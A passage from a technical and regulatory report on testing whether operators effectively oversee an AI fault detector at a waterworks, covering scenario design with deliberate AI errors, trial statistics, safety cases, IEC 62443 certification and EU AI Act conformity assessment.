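|---|---|---|
| Detected fault | The pump slows and the detector raises an alarm | Restore the dose in time |
| Missed fault | The pump slows and the detector raises no alarm | Notice the falling dose on the ordinary screens |
| False alarm | The dose is right but the detector raises an alarm | Check, then leave the dosing alone |
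| Wrong diagnosis | The aid blames the sensor when the pump is worn | Reject the diagnosis and restore the dose |
| AI outage | The detector stops without warning, and later the pump slows | Notice the outage and check the dose another way |
| Normal operation | Nothing | Leave the dosing alone |

Operators should know that the AI can be wrong, as they would at work, but not which scenarios contain errors or how many there are. A computer can randomize the scenario order. Scorers should work from recordings of the dose and the operators' actions, preferably without knowing what the AI was supposed to get wrong. NuScale's observers followed scripted cues and answers, which reduced the risk of accidental hints.

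### Harm prevented, harm caused and time

Harm prevented is the rate at which unsafe water leaves the simulated plant with the AI alone, minus the rate with the AI and operators together. Harmful interventions are runs in which the water would have stayed safe had the operators done nothing, but they made it unsafe or needlessly cut off supply. A test that contained only faults would miss these interventions.

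The team should time each run from the start of the fault until the dose is safe again. If a crew hasn't finished after 20 minutes, the team should record the run as "longer than 20 minutes", because leaving out the slowest runs would make crews look faster than they are.

The raw totals will be misleading, because AI errors are much more common in the test than in operation. Suppose half the fault scenarios are missed faults, and crews fail in 12% of the detected faults and 70% of the missed ones. The raw failure rate is 41%. In operation the detector misses only 10% of faults, so the estimate for the real plant is:

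0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.178

An AI that switched pumps at every alarm, without waiting for the crew, would stop more dosing faults than the crew and the AI together. It would have the dose back in range about seven minutes after the fault started, and would fail only on the 10% of faults that the detector misses. The operator would mainly help by avoiding up to 526 needless changeovers a year. Whether that justifies waiting for a person depends on how dangerous a changeover is, and the utility can't discover this trade-off unless it tests the AI alone.

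### How many trials are enough

If a chain fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without failure with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual LOPA credit requires p to be at most 0.1. To show this with 95% confidence, the utility needs a test that a chain failing 10% of the time would pass no more than 5% of the time. Such a chain has a 5.2% chance (0.9²⁸) of getting through 28 trials without a failure and a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of getting through 29, so the utility needs 29 trials without a failure. A test that allows some failures needs more trials.

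| Claimed failure probability | Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true probability is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 | 29 | 0 | 23% |
| At most 0.1 | 46 | 1 | 32% |
| At most 0.1 | 180 | 11 | 81% |
| At most 0.01 | 299 | 0 | 22% |

The last column shows that a good plant can easily fail a short test. A chain that fails 5% of the time, half the allowed rate, passes the 29-trial test only about 23% of the time. The improved waterworks chain, which fails 7% of the time, would pass about one time in eight. To give good crews a reasonable chance of passing, a utility has to pay for a much longer test.

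The utility should decide beforehand how many times it will attempt the short test, and report every attempt. If it could repeat the test until the crews passed, an oversight chain that fails exactly 10% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

These figures also assume that the scenarios occur in the same proportions as in operation. If the test used 29 faults and the detector missed its usual share, it would miss only about three, too few to show whether operators can catch the faults it misses. The utility would need to test a separate set of missed faults and then weight the results as above.

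Comparing two conditions takes even more trials. If crews failed 20% of the time alone and 10% with the AI, the utility would need about 200 trials in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the same crews in both conditions could reduce that number.

### Why 60 trials may be worth only 27

A utility with few crews will want to use each of them several times. But a weak crew is likely to fail repeatedly, so five trials with one crew reveal less than one trial with each of five crews. Statisticians commonly adjust for this with an effective sample size:

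Effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number per crew, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same crew. When ρ is 0, one result doesn't help predict the crew's next, and when it is 1, every crew either always succeeds or always fails. Twelve crews that each run five scenarios give 60 trials. With a correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to 60 / 2.2, or about 27, independent trials, just short of the 29 needed.

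Giving each crew a sixth scenario would raise the total to 72 trials, equivalent to 28.8 independent ones. Adding a thirteenth crew with five scenarios would take only 65 trials and be equivalent to 29.5. At this correlation, a crew can never provide the equivalent of more than 3.3 independent trials, however often it takes part, so a waterworks with five crews could never exceed 17.

It could instead limit its claim to those five crews and test each one separately, which would take 145 trials at 29 per crew. With one drill per crew each month, the programme would take almost two and a half years, and by then some operators would have left and engineers would probably have retrained the detector.

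The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that every crew does the same number of trials and that one correlation describes them all. It also comes from the statistics of averages, so it is less accurate for rare failures. In a common model where crews' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, 60 trials without failure count as about 36 independent trials, instead of the 27 the formula gives. The correlation is also a guess, because a test in which nobody fails can't show whether failures cluster in particular crews.

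Results can also be correlated because crews face the same scenario. Both NuScale crews missed the same emergency declaration, and all 12 crews might mishandle a confusing dosing fault. Five scenarios are a small sample of possible faults, even if a hundred crews run them.

### Simulators, digital twins, drills and exercises

Few waterworks have anything like NuScale's simulator. A cheaper option is a digital twin, a software model of the plant that engineers keep updated with the plant's current data. The twin can feed thousands of simulated faults to the detector overnight. Engineers can also connect it to copies of the operators' screens to make a basic simulator.

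| Setting | Realism | Safety | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scope simulator | High for screens and teamwork, lower for boredom and consequences | No risk to the plant | Detection, decisions and timing, including severe faults |
| Digital twin without a crew | Depends on how well it models faults | No risk to the plant | The AI alone, over many faults |
| Unannounced drill in the live plant | Highest, with the real shift and its other work | Some risk, so only mild faults | Response time, authority and working controls |
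| GridEx | Realistic communication, simulated attacks | Separate from grid operation | Coordination and emergency plans |
| Liberty Eclipse | Real equipment on an isolated grid | Little risk to customers | Technical defence and recovery |

A digital twin can be wrong about the same faults the detector misses. If engineers build both from the same records of normal operation, neither is based on real dosing faults, and the simulated faults may be cleaner than those a worn pump produces. Staging a few mild faults in the real plant would help check the twin.

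Those live trials need tight limits. To stage a missed fault, an engineer could move the dose slightly within the test band while withholding the detector's alarm. A false alarm is easier to stage, since the engineer only has to add it to the screen. As in the fallback drill, an engineer must be able to end the trial, and genuine alarms must still reach the operator.

Large exercises test different things. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North America's grid, runs GridEx every two years. Utilities and government agencies respond to scripted reports of cyber and physical attacks, which shows whether they know whom to call and whether their plans are compatible. The US Department of Energy's Liberty Eclipse is more hands-on and has used real grid equipment on Plum Island, New York. But an organisation may face only one main scenario in such an exercise, so even an excellent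 performance adds little to the 29 trials. The waterworks would learn more about its dosing alarm from a ten-minute drill on an ordinary night.

### When crews expect a test

Crews who expect trouble, as NuScale's presumably did during seven weeks of testing, tend to watch more closely and may also intervene more readily. In the earlier signal detection example, crew B caught fewer wrong diagnoses than crew A only because it needed more evidence before acting. Suspicion alone could make crew B behave like crew A during a test, with no improvement in skill.

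Including correct AI outputs in the test helps expose this effect. Crew B's rejection rate for correct diagnoses would rise from 2% to 16% at the same time. If the crew rejects far more correct diagnoses in a test than on ordinary shifts, its score for catching errors is probably inflated.

A busy simulator session also leaves out the tedium of the job. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, warn that automation can produce long periods of low engagement followed by a sudden surge of mental work. To reproduce that pattern, the waterworks would need full-length shifts in which usually nothing happens. Such shifts are expensive to run in a simulator, but the plant already runs them every night.

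Airport security tests screeners during ordinary shifts with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. The waterworks could similarly insert an occasional false alarm or wrong diagnosis and tell the operator afterwards. But frequent tests would add to the alarm load, and operators might begin to dismiss real alarms as tests. They would have to give every alarm the full response until someone confirmed that it was a test.

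Staff should agree to the programme in advance without knowing the dates. Managers should use the results to improve screens, training and staffing. If they use them to punish individuals, operators will have a reason to warn each other about tests and to hide near misses. Comparing announced with unannounced drills would show how much expecting a drill affects the results at this plant.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

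Real dosing faults are rare and the waterworks can't run hundreds of drills with every crew, so it will never prove a very low failure probability by observing the whole chain. It can instead use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones that the waterworks can test separately.

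Validation specialists have been moving towards evaluating control rooms in stages. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* proposes that repeated evaluations of early prototypes can form the basis of a safety case for a modernised control room, instead of relying only on a final test. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) treats validation as a process that continues throughout a system's life and combines data from each stage.

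Take the claim that the improved waterworks chain fails in at most 10% of faults:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Best estimate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the fault | 30 misses in 1,000 faults replayed on the digital twin | 3% | 4% |
| The operator responds late | 30 timed responses with a median of 2.5 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.8 | 2% | 6% |
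| The operator responds wrongly | 2 wrong decisions in 100 simulator trials | 2% | 6% |

Dividing the claim makes better use of each kind of evidence. A computer can easily replay 1,000 faults. In crew drills, recording response times gives more information than recording only passes and failures. Thirty drills with no late response would show only that fewer than about 10% of responses are late. Using the 30 measured times lowers that limit to 6%, provided response times are lognormally distributed.

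The best estimates add up to about 7%, which meets the claim, but the upper limits add up to 16%. That total is too pessimistic because all three parts are unlikely to be at their limits together. A fairer calculation still gives an upper limit slightly above 10%, before allowing for a standby pump that fails to start or for repeated use of the same crews. So the waterworks probably meets the claim but hasn't yet proved it.

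The table also shows where to spend money. Another 1,000 replays would hardly change the result, because most of the uncertainty is about the operators. The utility could instead run more simulator trials and timed drills, or make switching to the standby pump the fixed first step and then test the new procedure.

Adding the parts is valid only if the table includes every way the chain can fail, and a shared cause of failure is easy to leave out. If one faulty sensor misleads both the detector and the operator, clean replays and good simulator decisions may not reveal the problem. The utility therefore needs to run at least some trials of the whole chain with that sensor giving false readings.

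People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that this had undermined its safety case. As a precaution, the utility can pay an outsider to look for reasons the claim might be false. It can also write down beforehand which events would make it withdraw the claim, such as four failures in ten drills, or retraining the detector without repeating the replays.

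## What an IEC 62443 certificate shows about oversight

A utility may hold a certificate for its control system without ever having tested its crews, and its insurers and customers may take the certificate as proof that the AI is under control. The certificate usually refers to IEC 62443, a series of cybersecurity standards that the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the IEC develop together. A 2024 industry survey found that organisations used it more than any other standard for OT compliance, according to the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026), a guide for plant owners seeking certification.

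The IEC 62443 series defines a control system as the people, hardware, software, procedures and policies that can affect safe, secure and reliable operation. The night-shift operator is therefore part of the system that the waterworks certifies. The individual requirements determine whether anyone checks how well that operator performs.

### Who has to do what

| Part | Who it addresses | What it requires | Example at the waterworks |
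|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Plant owner | Policies and procedures for running the system securely | Rules on who may change the dose and who responds to an intrusion |
| 2-4 | Service providers | Processes for secure installation and maintenance | How a contractor installs and updates the detector |
| 3-2 | Plant owner, often with an integrator | A security risk assessment | How strong an attacker the dosing controls must withstand |
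| 3-3 | Suppliers, integrators and owners of whole systems | Technical security functions | Logins, logs and network limits across the SCADA system |
| 4-1 | Product suppliers | A secure development process | How the detector's maker designs, tests and patches it |
| 4-2 | Product suppliers | Technical security functions of one component | The detector software, a PLC or a network switch |

The word "operator" can mislead readers of these standards. Part 2-1 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024) uses "asset owner" for both the plant owner and the operator of the system, meaning the organisation that runs it. *Security from the operator's view*, PLCnext Engineer's help text for users of an industrial controller, similarly lists duties of "the plant operator", such as keeping an inventory of devices and a disaster recovery plan. These duties belong to the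 utility, but a manager could easily mistake them for requirements on the person in the control room.

### Zones and security levels

Under part 3-2, the owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements, linked by communication channels called conduits. The owner must separate business systems from control systems and keep safety-related equipment apart. The standard also recommends separating wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and those connected through outside networks. At the waterworks, the dosing PLC, the detector and the operators' screens might form one zone, and an automatic shut-off another. This would make it harder for one intruder to defeat both the operator and the shut-off.

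Each zone has a security level from 1 to 4 for the strength of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers highly motivated attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. The series uses the scale in three ways:

- The target level is what the owner wants for the zone after assessing the risk.
- The capability level is what a product can provide if someone configures it properly.
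- The achieved level is what the zone actually provides once it is in operation.

Suppose the waterworks sets a target security level of 2 for the dosing zone and buys a PLC with a capability level of 2. If an engineer leaves the factory password in place, the zone's achieved level is lower, but the PLC's certificate is still correct.

The standard doesn't prescribe how to derive a target security level from the risk. Two waterworks with identical pumps could therefore choose targets of 1 and 3, and both could earn a certificate. A security level also doesn't correspond to a probability of failure on demand. Cybersecurity and functional safety have separate levels, as Belliardi (2026) explains in slides on the IEC's standards, although each analysis should take account of the other.

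### The requirements closest to oversight

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 group their technical requirements under seven foundational requirements: identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability.

"Timely response to events" sounds most like human oversight. A European draft amendment to part 4-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* describes it as the capabilities needed to notify the proper authority of a security violation, report evidence and take timely corrective action. For a component, however, this category contains only two requirements, covering access to audit logs and continuous monitoring, and a product can meet both even if nobody reads the logs.

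| Requirement | What has to exist | Kind of evidence | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to audit logs | Authorised people or tools can read the logs | Technical capability | Nobody reads them |
| Continuous monitoring | Others can monitor the product for security breaches | Technical capability | Staff ignore the alerts because most are false |
| User authority | The system enforces permissions, and the owner has rules for granting them | Technical capability and documented process | The operator may stop the AI but hesitates |
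| Essential functions | Security measures leave the operator able to see and control the equipment | Technical capability | The operator misreads the screen |
| Event detection, reporting and logging | The owner has procedures for recording security events | Documented process, with technical support | The record is complete but the response is late |
| Event analysis and incident response | The owner has procedures, and staff follow them | Documented process | Staff follow them too slowly |

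None of these requirements calls for a demonstrated human result, such as the share of faults that operators handle in time.

The requirement to protect essential functions comes closest to supporting oversight. These include safety functions, control of equipment that must stay available, and the operator's ability to "view and manipulate" that equipment. Access controls must not block these functions, which must continue when a firewall cuts a zone off from the rest of the network. A login screen that locked the operator out during a dosing fault would break this rule. Meeting the requirement helps to show that the operator could intervene, but not that the operator would notice the fault.

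Rules on user authority can even hinder a quick response. Part 2-1 includes a requirement on multiple approvals. If the waterworks required two approvals to switch to the standby pump, an operator working alone on the night shift couldn't do it. The protection of essential functions should rule this out, but an assessor would have to recognise the conflict.

The 2024 edition of part 2-1 has nine requirements on events and incidents, covering detection, reporting, logging, analysis, incident response and vulnerability handling. It sets requirements for policies and procedures, and it allows for old equipment that may lack some technical functions. For example, an owner whose PLC can't keep a log may compensate with another security measure.

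PLCnext Engineer, which summarises a draft of this edition, adds that the owner must define a secure state for the plant to enter if a security breach prevents normal operation. The waterworks would then have to decide what the dosing pump should do after an attack. That is useful, but a written decision is weaker evidence than a drill in which the crew puts the pump into that state within the time limit.

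### Maturity levels

IEC 62443 grades processes separately from technology. At maturity level 1, staff improvise. At level 2, the organisation has written procedures or training. At level 3, it has evidence that staff consistently follow them. At level 4, it uses suitable metrics to show that the process is effective or improving.

Only level 4 could require the kind of evidence needed to show that oversight works. The waterworks might choose to measure the share of dosing alarms that operators resolve within the 13 minutes available. But it could instead choose to measure the share of staff who completed annual training, which would not show how often operators respond too late.

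### How a product earns its certificate

The IEC writes the standards but doesn't certify anything. Under IECEE, the international certification system that operates under the IEC, a supplier applies to a national certification body, a recognised laboratory evaluates the product or process, and the national body issues the certificate. IECEE's catalogue includes part 4-2 (IEC, 2019) and the new edition of part 2-1 (IEC, 2024), but a catalogue entry doesn't show that anyone certifies plant owners against that edition.

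ISASecure is the certification brand of the ISA Security Compliance Institute, an industry consortium. Accredited private bodies carry out its evaluations, and it has separate certificates for a supplier's development process, for whole control systems and for components. ABB's *System 800xA is ISASecure®* describes two of these. The control system is certified for the functions that part 3-3 requires at security level 1, and the organisation that develops it is certified for its development process under part 4-1. ABB also reports tests of how well the system withstands network attacks. The certificates show that the system has the security functions for level 1, but not whether a plant's engineers have configured them or whether its operators can cope with the alarms.

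IEC TS 62443-6-2 (IEC, 2025) sets out how to evaluate a component against part 4-2. The supplier must already have a development process that follows part 4-1. The contents list of the European edition, CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), divides the evaluation into two steps.

The evaluator first reviews the product's security context (where customers will use it and what protection they will provide around it), the threats the supplier has identified, and the requirements the supplier has selected. The evaluator then reviews evidence that includes design documents, security instructions for customers, test results for each requirement, and reports on security testing. This testing can include penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The evaluator also considers how independent the testers were.

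Some items only require the evaluator to "check", that is, make a simple comparison, while others require expert analysis. The final report covers the results for each requirement, a vulnerability analysis and an overall assessment.

A product can rely on the customer's system to meet some requirements, as long as the documentation explains what the customer must provide. For instance, the detector might depend on the waterworks' central login server to identify users. If nobody connects it to that server, the plant lacks that protection even though the product still qualifies for its certificate.

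Suppose two suppliers submit anomaly detectors for IEC 62443 certification. The detectors have the same logins, logs and update system, but one misses 10% of dosing faults and the other misses 60%. The evaluation should reach the same result for both, because it tests whether an attacker can misuse the software, not whether the alarms are right. A certified detector therefore still needs to be tested by replaying faults through it.

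### What a certified service provider has shown

A contractor that installs or maintains the detector can seek certification under part 2-4. Assessors evaluate the contractor using the method in IEC TS 62443-6-1, also part of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024). The contractor chooses which services and requirements to have assessed, and a maturity level for each requirement. Outside assessors may evaluate only requirements at level 2 or higher.

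For level 2, the contractor provides "evidence of existence", meaning written procedures, training materials and training records. For level 3, it adds "proof of execution" by showing that it has carried out the process for at least one plant owner. For level 4, it provides performance measures and evidence of continuous improvement, typically over a year after reaching level 3.

A contractor's evidence for level 3 can come from work for another owner, such as a refinery, so the contractor could qualify and still set up the waterworks' alarm logging badly. The method also evaluates each requirement separately and doesn't define an overall maturity level, so a buyer told that a contractor "is at level 3" should ask which requirements that covers.

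### Assessing a plant instead of a product

Site assessment is newer, and ISASecure's programme for working plants took effect on 17 February 2026, according to its *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification*. The programme covers parts 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3 of IEC 62443, so it includes the owner's procedures and staff training as well as the equipment.

The owner can choose an inspection, which produces a report on each requirement at one point in time, or a certification, which also produces a certificate valid for three years. Both use the same evaluation. For a certificate, the process runs as follows:

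1. The owner applies and defines what is to be assessed, with lists of equipment, zones, service providers and procedures.
2. The certification body confirms that the plant is eligible and usually identifies gaps before the formal evaluation.
3. The two sides agree on a plan.
4. Assessors evaluate how the owner assessed security risks and divided the plant into zones.
5. They check that the owner and its service providers have documented the required procedures, which corresponds to maturity level 2.
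6. They look for evidence that people follow those procedures and that the plant uses its technical security functions, which corresponds to level 3.
7. If the plant passes, the certification body issues the certificate and reviews the plant in each of the next two years.

Assessors gather evidence from documents, observation and tests. They may interview operations staff, inspect networks and look at system settings. At a large site they can examine a representative sample of zones. A product certificate shows that the product has the required functions, so the assessor can go straight to how the plant uses them.

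To pass, the plant must have no applicable requirement rated "not met" at maturity levels 2 and 3. It doesn't have to reach level 4, the only level that requires performance metrics. The owner can also justify leaving out some requirements, for example because the documented risk doesn't warrant them or the zone's target level is too low for them to apply.

A plant can earn the certificate before it starts operating, so its operators may not yet have responded to a real alarm. The ISA Security Compliance Institute considers a system ready for assessment once the owner has commissioned it, completed the security documentation and trained the staff.

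Assessors need the owner's approval for any test that might affect the plant, and they must not compromise its safety or availability. These rules are sensible, but they make an unannounced drill with a deliberately introduced dosing fault unlikely unless the owner proposes one.

### A certified waterworks with a late operator

Suppose the waterworks has passed the site assessment, and one night the dosing pump slows because of wear. The detector raises its alarm two minutes later, and the system logs it correctly. The operator is busy with a burst main and takes 16 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault and decide to switch pumps. The changeover is complete at minute 20 and the concentration recovers at minute 23, so unsafe water leaves the plant for three minutes.

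The waterworks would probably not fail any of the requirements. A worn pump isn't a security event, so the rules on event analysis and incident response don't apply. The protection of essential functions requires only that the operator has the necessary permission, the screens show the readings and the controls work, and all of this was true. The times in the log are correct, and they clearly show that the operator was late.

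Now suppose an intruder slowed the pump. The requirements on security events apply, but the plant still meets most of them. It detected, reported and recorded the event, and staff followed the incident procedure, but too slowly. Whether that delay breaches a requirement depends on what the waterworks wrote in the procedure.

If the procedure requires operators to "respond promptly", the assessor has no limit to compare with the 16 minutes they took. If it requires a response within 13 minutes, the log shows that they broke the plant's own rule. The assessor could then conclude that the utility falls short of maturity level 3, which requires staff to follow the procedure consistently. A utility is thus more likely to fail if its procedure sets a specific time limit, even though the limit makes the procedure more useful.

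Even with a 13-minute limit, an assessor might see nothing wrong. The waterworks' operators respond late to 12% of the faults that the detector catches. If three such faults occurred during the life of a certificate, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the operators responded to all of them on time.

### Whether this is a fair criticism

Defenders of the series can reply that it was written to address cybersecurity, not to validate operators or AI. The introduction to part 2-1 supports them, since it states that the requirements focus on cybersecurity, defined as protection against unauthorised access or attack. These standards don't measure how an operator responds to a worn pump, or the quality of the pump itself, and neither omission is a defect.

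The reply is right about the standards, but it also concedes that the certificate can't prove effective oversight. A reader has some reason to expect more, because IEC's most significant concerns include an attack that stops a system from performing "the correct functions in the required timeframe", and the definition of a control system includes its personnel. An attack on the dosing does harm only if the people and equipment fail to stop it within 20 minutes. Under the series, the owner considers that outcome when assessing risk, but the certificates don't require anyone to time the crew's response.

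The certificate can still give a safety case limited support. Every test of the crew depends on records, and the requirements on logging and synchronised clocks make those records more trustworthy. Access controls make it less likely that someone has altered the detector since its last test. Part 2-1 also requires a software inventory and change control. If the waterworks treats each retrained version of the detector as a change, the change control process can prompt engineers to repeat the fault replays and crew drills.

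A utility could show its next assessor how well its operators perform by writing the 13-minute limit into its incident procedure, drilling every shift and inviting the assessor to watch. The drill should start with a simulated attack on the dosing, because an assessor could reasonably treat an ordinary pump fault as outside the standard. One observed success would still be far short of the 29 trials needed to support a failure probability of 0.1.

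### Extending the series to AI

ISA and the IEC have begun to discuss how IEC 62443 applies to AI, but no published part appears to set AI-specific requirements. An AI detector is software, so the existing parts already apply to its security.

The main publication so far is a position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, which ISA (2025) announced on 6 November. In the announcement, ISA says that ISA/IEC 62443 has a key role in ensuring that AI systems are transparent, secure, reliable and suited to OT. The series clearly helps with security, but the claims about transparency and reliability seem too strong, since its seven foundational requirements don't cover whether an alarm is correct or whether an operator can understand it. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA), an industry group that promotes the series, publicised the paper under the slogan "Safety and Standards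 First" in *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*. A position paper can influence future standards, but an assessor can't fail a plant for ignoring it.

The IEC's work is at a similarly early stage. Belliardi presented the slides on its cybersecurity and safety standards in May 2026 at a NIST workshop on AI in manufacturing, in a session on gaps in standards and a roadmap for filling them.

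The European draft amendment to part 4-2 is further along, but it is meant to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, rather than to address AI. The draft would add a full evaluation method and a set of defined security test modules. It would also redefine a security level as a set of measures that supports "a degree of risk reduction", whereas the current definition refers to confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. The consultation closed on 5 June 2026, and the listed publication date is August 2027. The draft's table of contents includes no requirement on AI, so the amendment would probably change how evaluators test a detector's security without adding a test of its accuracy.

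ISASecure's site assessment excludes cases in which cloud software can directly or indirectly change the equipment. A model that adjusts the waterworks' dosing pump from a supplier's data centre would be ineligible. A cloud detector that only sends alarms could presumably qualify if it met the requirements for remote access and the owner included it in the risk assessment. However, operators change the dose in response to its alarms, and it is unclear whether that counts as an indirect change.

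## How compliance with the EU oversight requirement is assessed and kept current

From 2 December 2027, providers must put a CE marking on any high-risk AI system they sell to EU waterworks. The marking indicates that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. For AI in infrastructure, the provider may be the only one who has checked this, with no independent inspection.

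### The provider assesses its own system

Article 43 sets the procedure. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, providers of infrastructure AI use "internal control", which doesn't involve a notified body (an outside organisation with official authority to assess products). The provider of the dosing detector would have to:

1. set up a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, later changes, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents;
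2. write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including an assessment of the oversight measures the detector needs;
3. check its quality system and documentation against the Act, and check that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation;
4. draw up a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and add the CE marking;
5. register the detector at national level, whereas most other high-risk systems go into an EU database.

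The provider must keep the documents for ten years and demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The authority may therefore review the evidence on oversight, but nobody outside the provider has to review it before the waterworks starts using the detector.

Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body if no harmonised standard or equivalent specification exists, but providers of infrastructure systems may assess their own products whether or not one exists. Without a standard, an infrastructure provider can choose its own measure of effective oversight and decide that its product passes. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure after considering how well internal control prevents risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

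### AI inside regulated products

When the AI is part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a large steam boiler, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in that law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. If a notified body assesses the boiler, it also has to consider whether people can effectively oversee the AI.

Under the amended Act, a manufacturer doesn't have to choose outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers can use that option for high-risk AI only if they also apply standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. They can't meet that condition until a standard or specification on human oversight is finished.

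Similar anomaly-detection software could therefore face an outside assessor in a boiler but not in a town's water supply.

### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests in support of a law. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards for the AI Act. The Commission said in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

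The standard's wording is therefore very important. If it required only a stop button and a training manual, a provider with both would be presumed to comply even if operators missed half the AI's errors. Most providers would probably run a test with operators if the standard required one. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then document how else they comply. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline.

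### The draft standard on human oversight

The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3, which Germany's standards body, DIN, published on 7 August 2026 and opened for comments until 7 October. The full text costs €105.20 or more, but the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. Several of the headings cover problems that arise at the waterworks.

| Heading in the draft | Why it matters at the waterworks | What the heading leaves open |
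|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Unsafe water leaves after 20 minutes | Whether anyone must measure how long operators take |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | An AI may adjust the pump every few seconds | Which safeguards must replace the operator |
| Overload and conflict | The operator may be dealing with a burst main | Whether there is a limit on workload or alarms |
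| Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures | The utility carries out some of the measures | Whether the utility must show that they work |
| Testing for automation bias | Operators may accept a wrong diagnosis | Whether the test is compulsory, who takes part and what counts as a pass |

The last heading is the best sign that the draft includes tests with people, since a human tendency is hard to test for without them. But the clause could make the test optional or let the provider use its own engineers. The next clause starts on the same page, so this one can hardly contain a method as detailed as the NRC's. The public material doesn't establish whether the standard would require anyone to test oversight with users.

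The draft covers all sectors and, according to DIN, is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. A waterworks that buys its detector is therefore not the main audience, though it is responsible for some of the measures.

The oversight standard was still a draft in November 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had promised the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026 and said a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. That date now looks unrealistic for the oversight standard because the drafters have to address the comments and the Commission has to review the result.

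A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, will offer guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of its comment period. The guidance may help a utility, but international guidance doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standard

People outside the drafting committee will find it hard to learn why the wording changes. The Commission cited data protection and copyright when it declined to release the committee's minutes and participant list, according to a letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, had complained that a few large companies dominated the work.

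In its reply, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee but took no part in the drafting. It also said it could not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard met the legal requirements.

In its decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of finished standards is meaningful. However, the Ombudsman suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness from the standards bodies, and publicised these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

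If the drafters weakened the clause on automation bias after the comment period, anyone who bought both versions could spot the change, but without greater openness they might not learn who had asked for it or why.

### What Spain's AI agency expects

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the most concrete official account of how to comply. Its guideline on human oversight came out of a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guideline isn't binding and predates the July amendment. Its examples are an insulin pump and a system that awards financial aid to families, so a plant owner has to adapt them.

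| Measure | Provider's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight | Build the technical means to meet the Act's requirements | Specify what its own process needs and run acceptance tests |
| Screens and controls | Supply an interface that technical and non-technical staff can understand | Use it to monitor the system |
| Governance | Supply guidance on running the oversight | Adapt it to its own organisation, train staff and test what they have learned |
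| Forced error | Supply a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs | Use it before launch and in training, and analyse how people respond |
| Level of autonomy | Build the necessary controls, including a way to stop the system at once | Decide whether people approve actions beforehand or can reverse them afterwards |

The forced-error mode comes closest to the crew trials described earlier. In the insulin example, the AI proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. At the waterworks, the diagnostic aid could report a sensor fault when the real problem is a worn pump. The mode should also be able to withhold an alarm, because the AutoCAMS experiments suggest that practice with one kind of error doesn't prepare people for another.

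AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live operation could lead to a real one. This restriction is sensible for insulin, but it would also rule out adding an occasional false alarm to an ordinary night shift, which is one of the few ways to observe operators who aren't expecting a test. A utility that wanted to run such live trials would have to explain why its limits on them make them safe.

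For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person approve each action in advance. Advance approval suits a diagnostic aid, but not an AI that adjusts the dosing pump every few seconds. AESIA recognises that such approval is often impossible at high volumes, and advises stricter checks and governance where people have less oversight.

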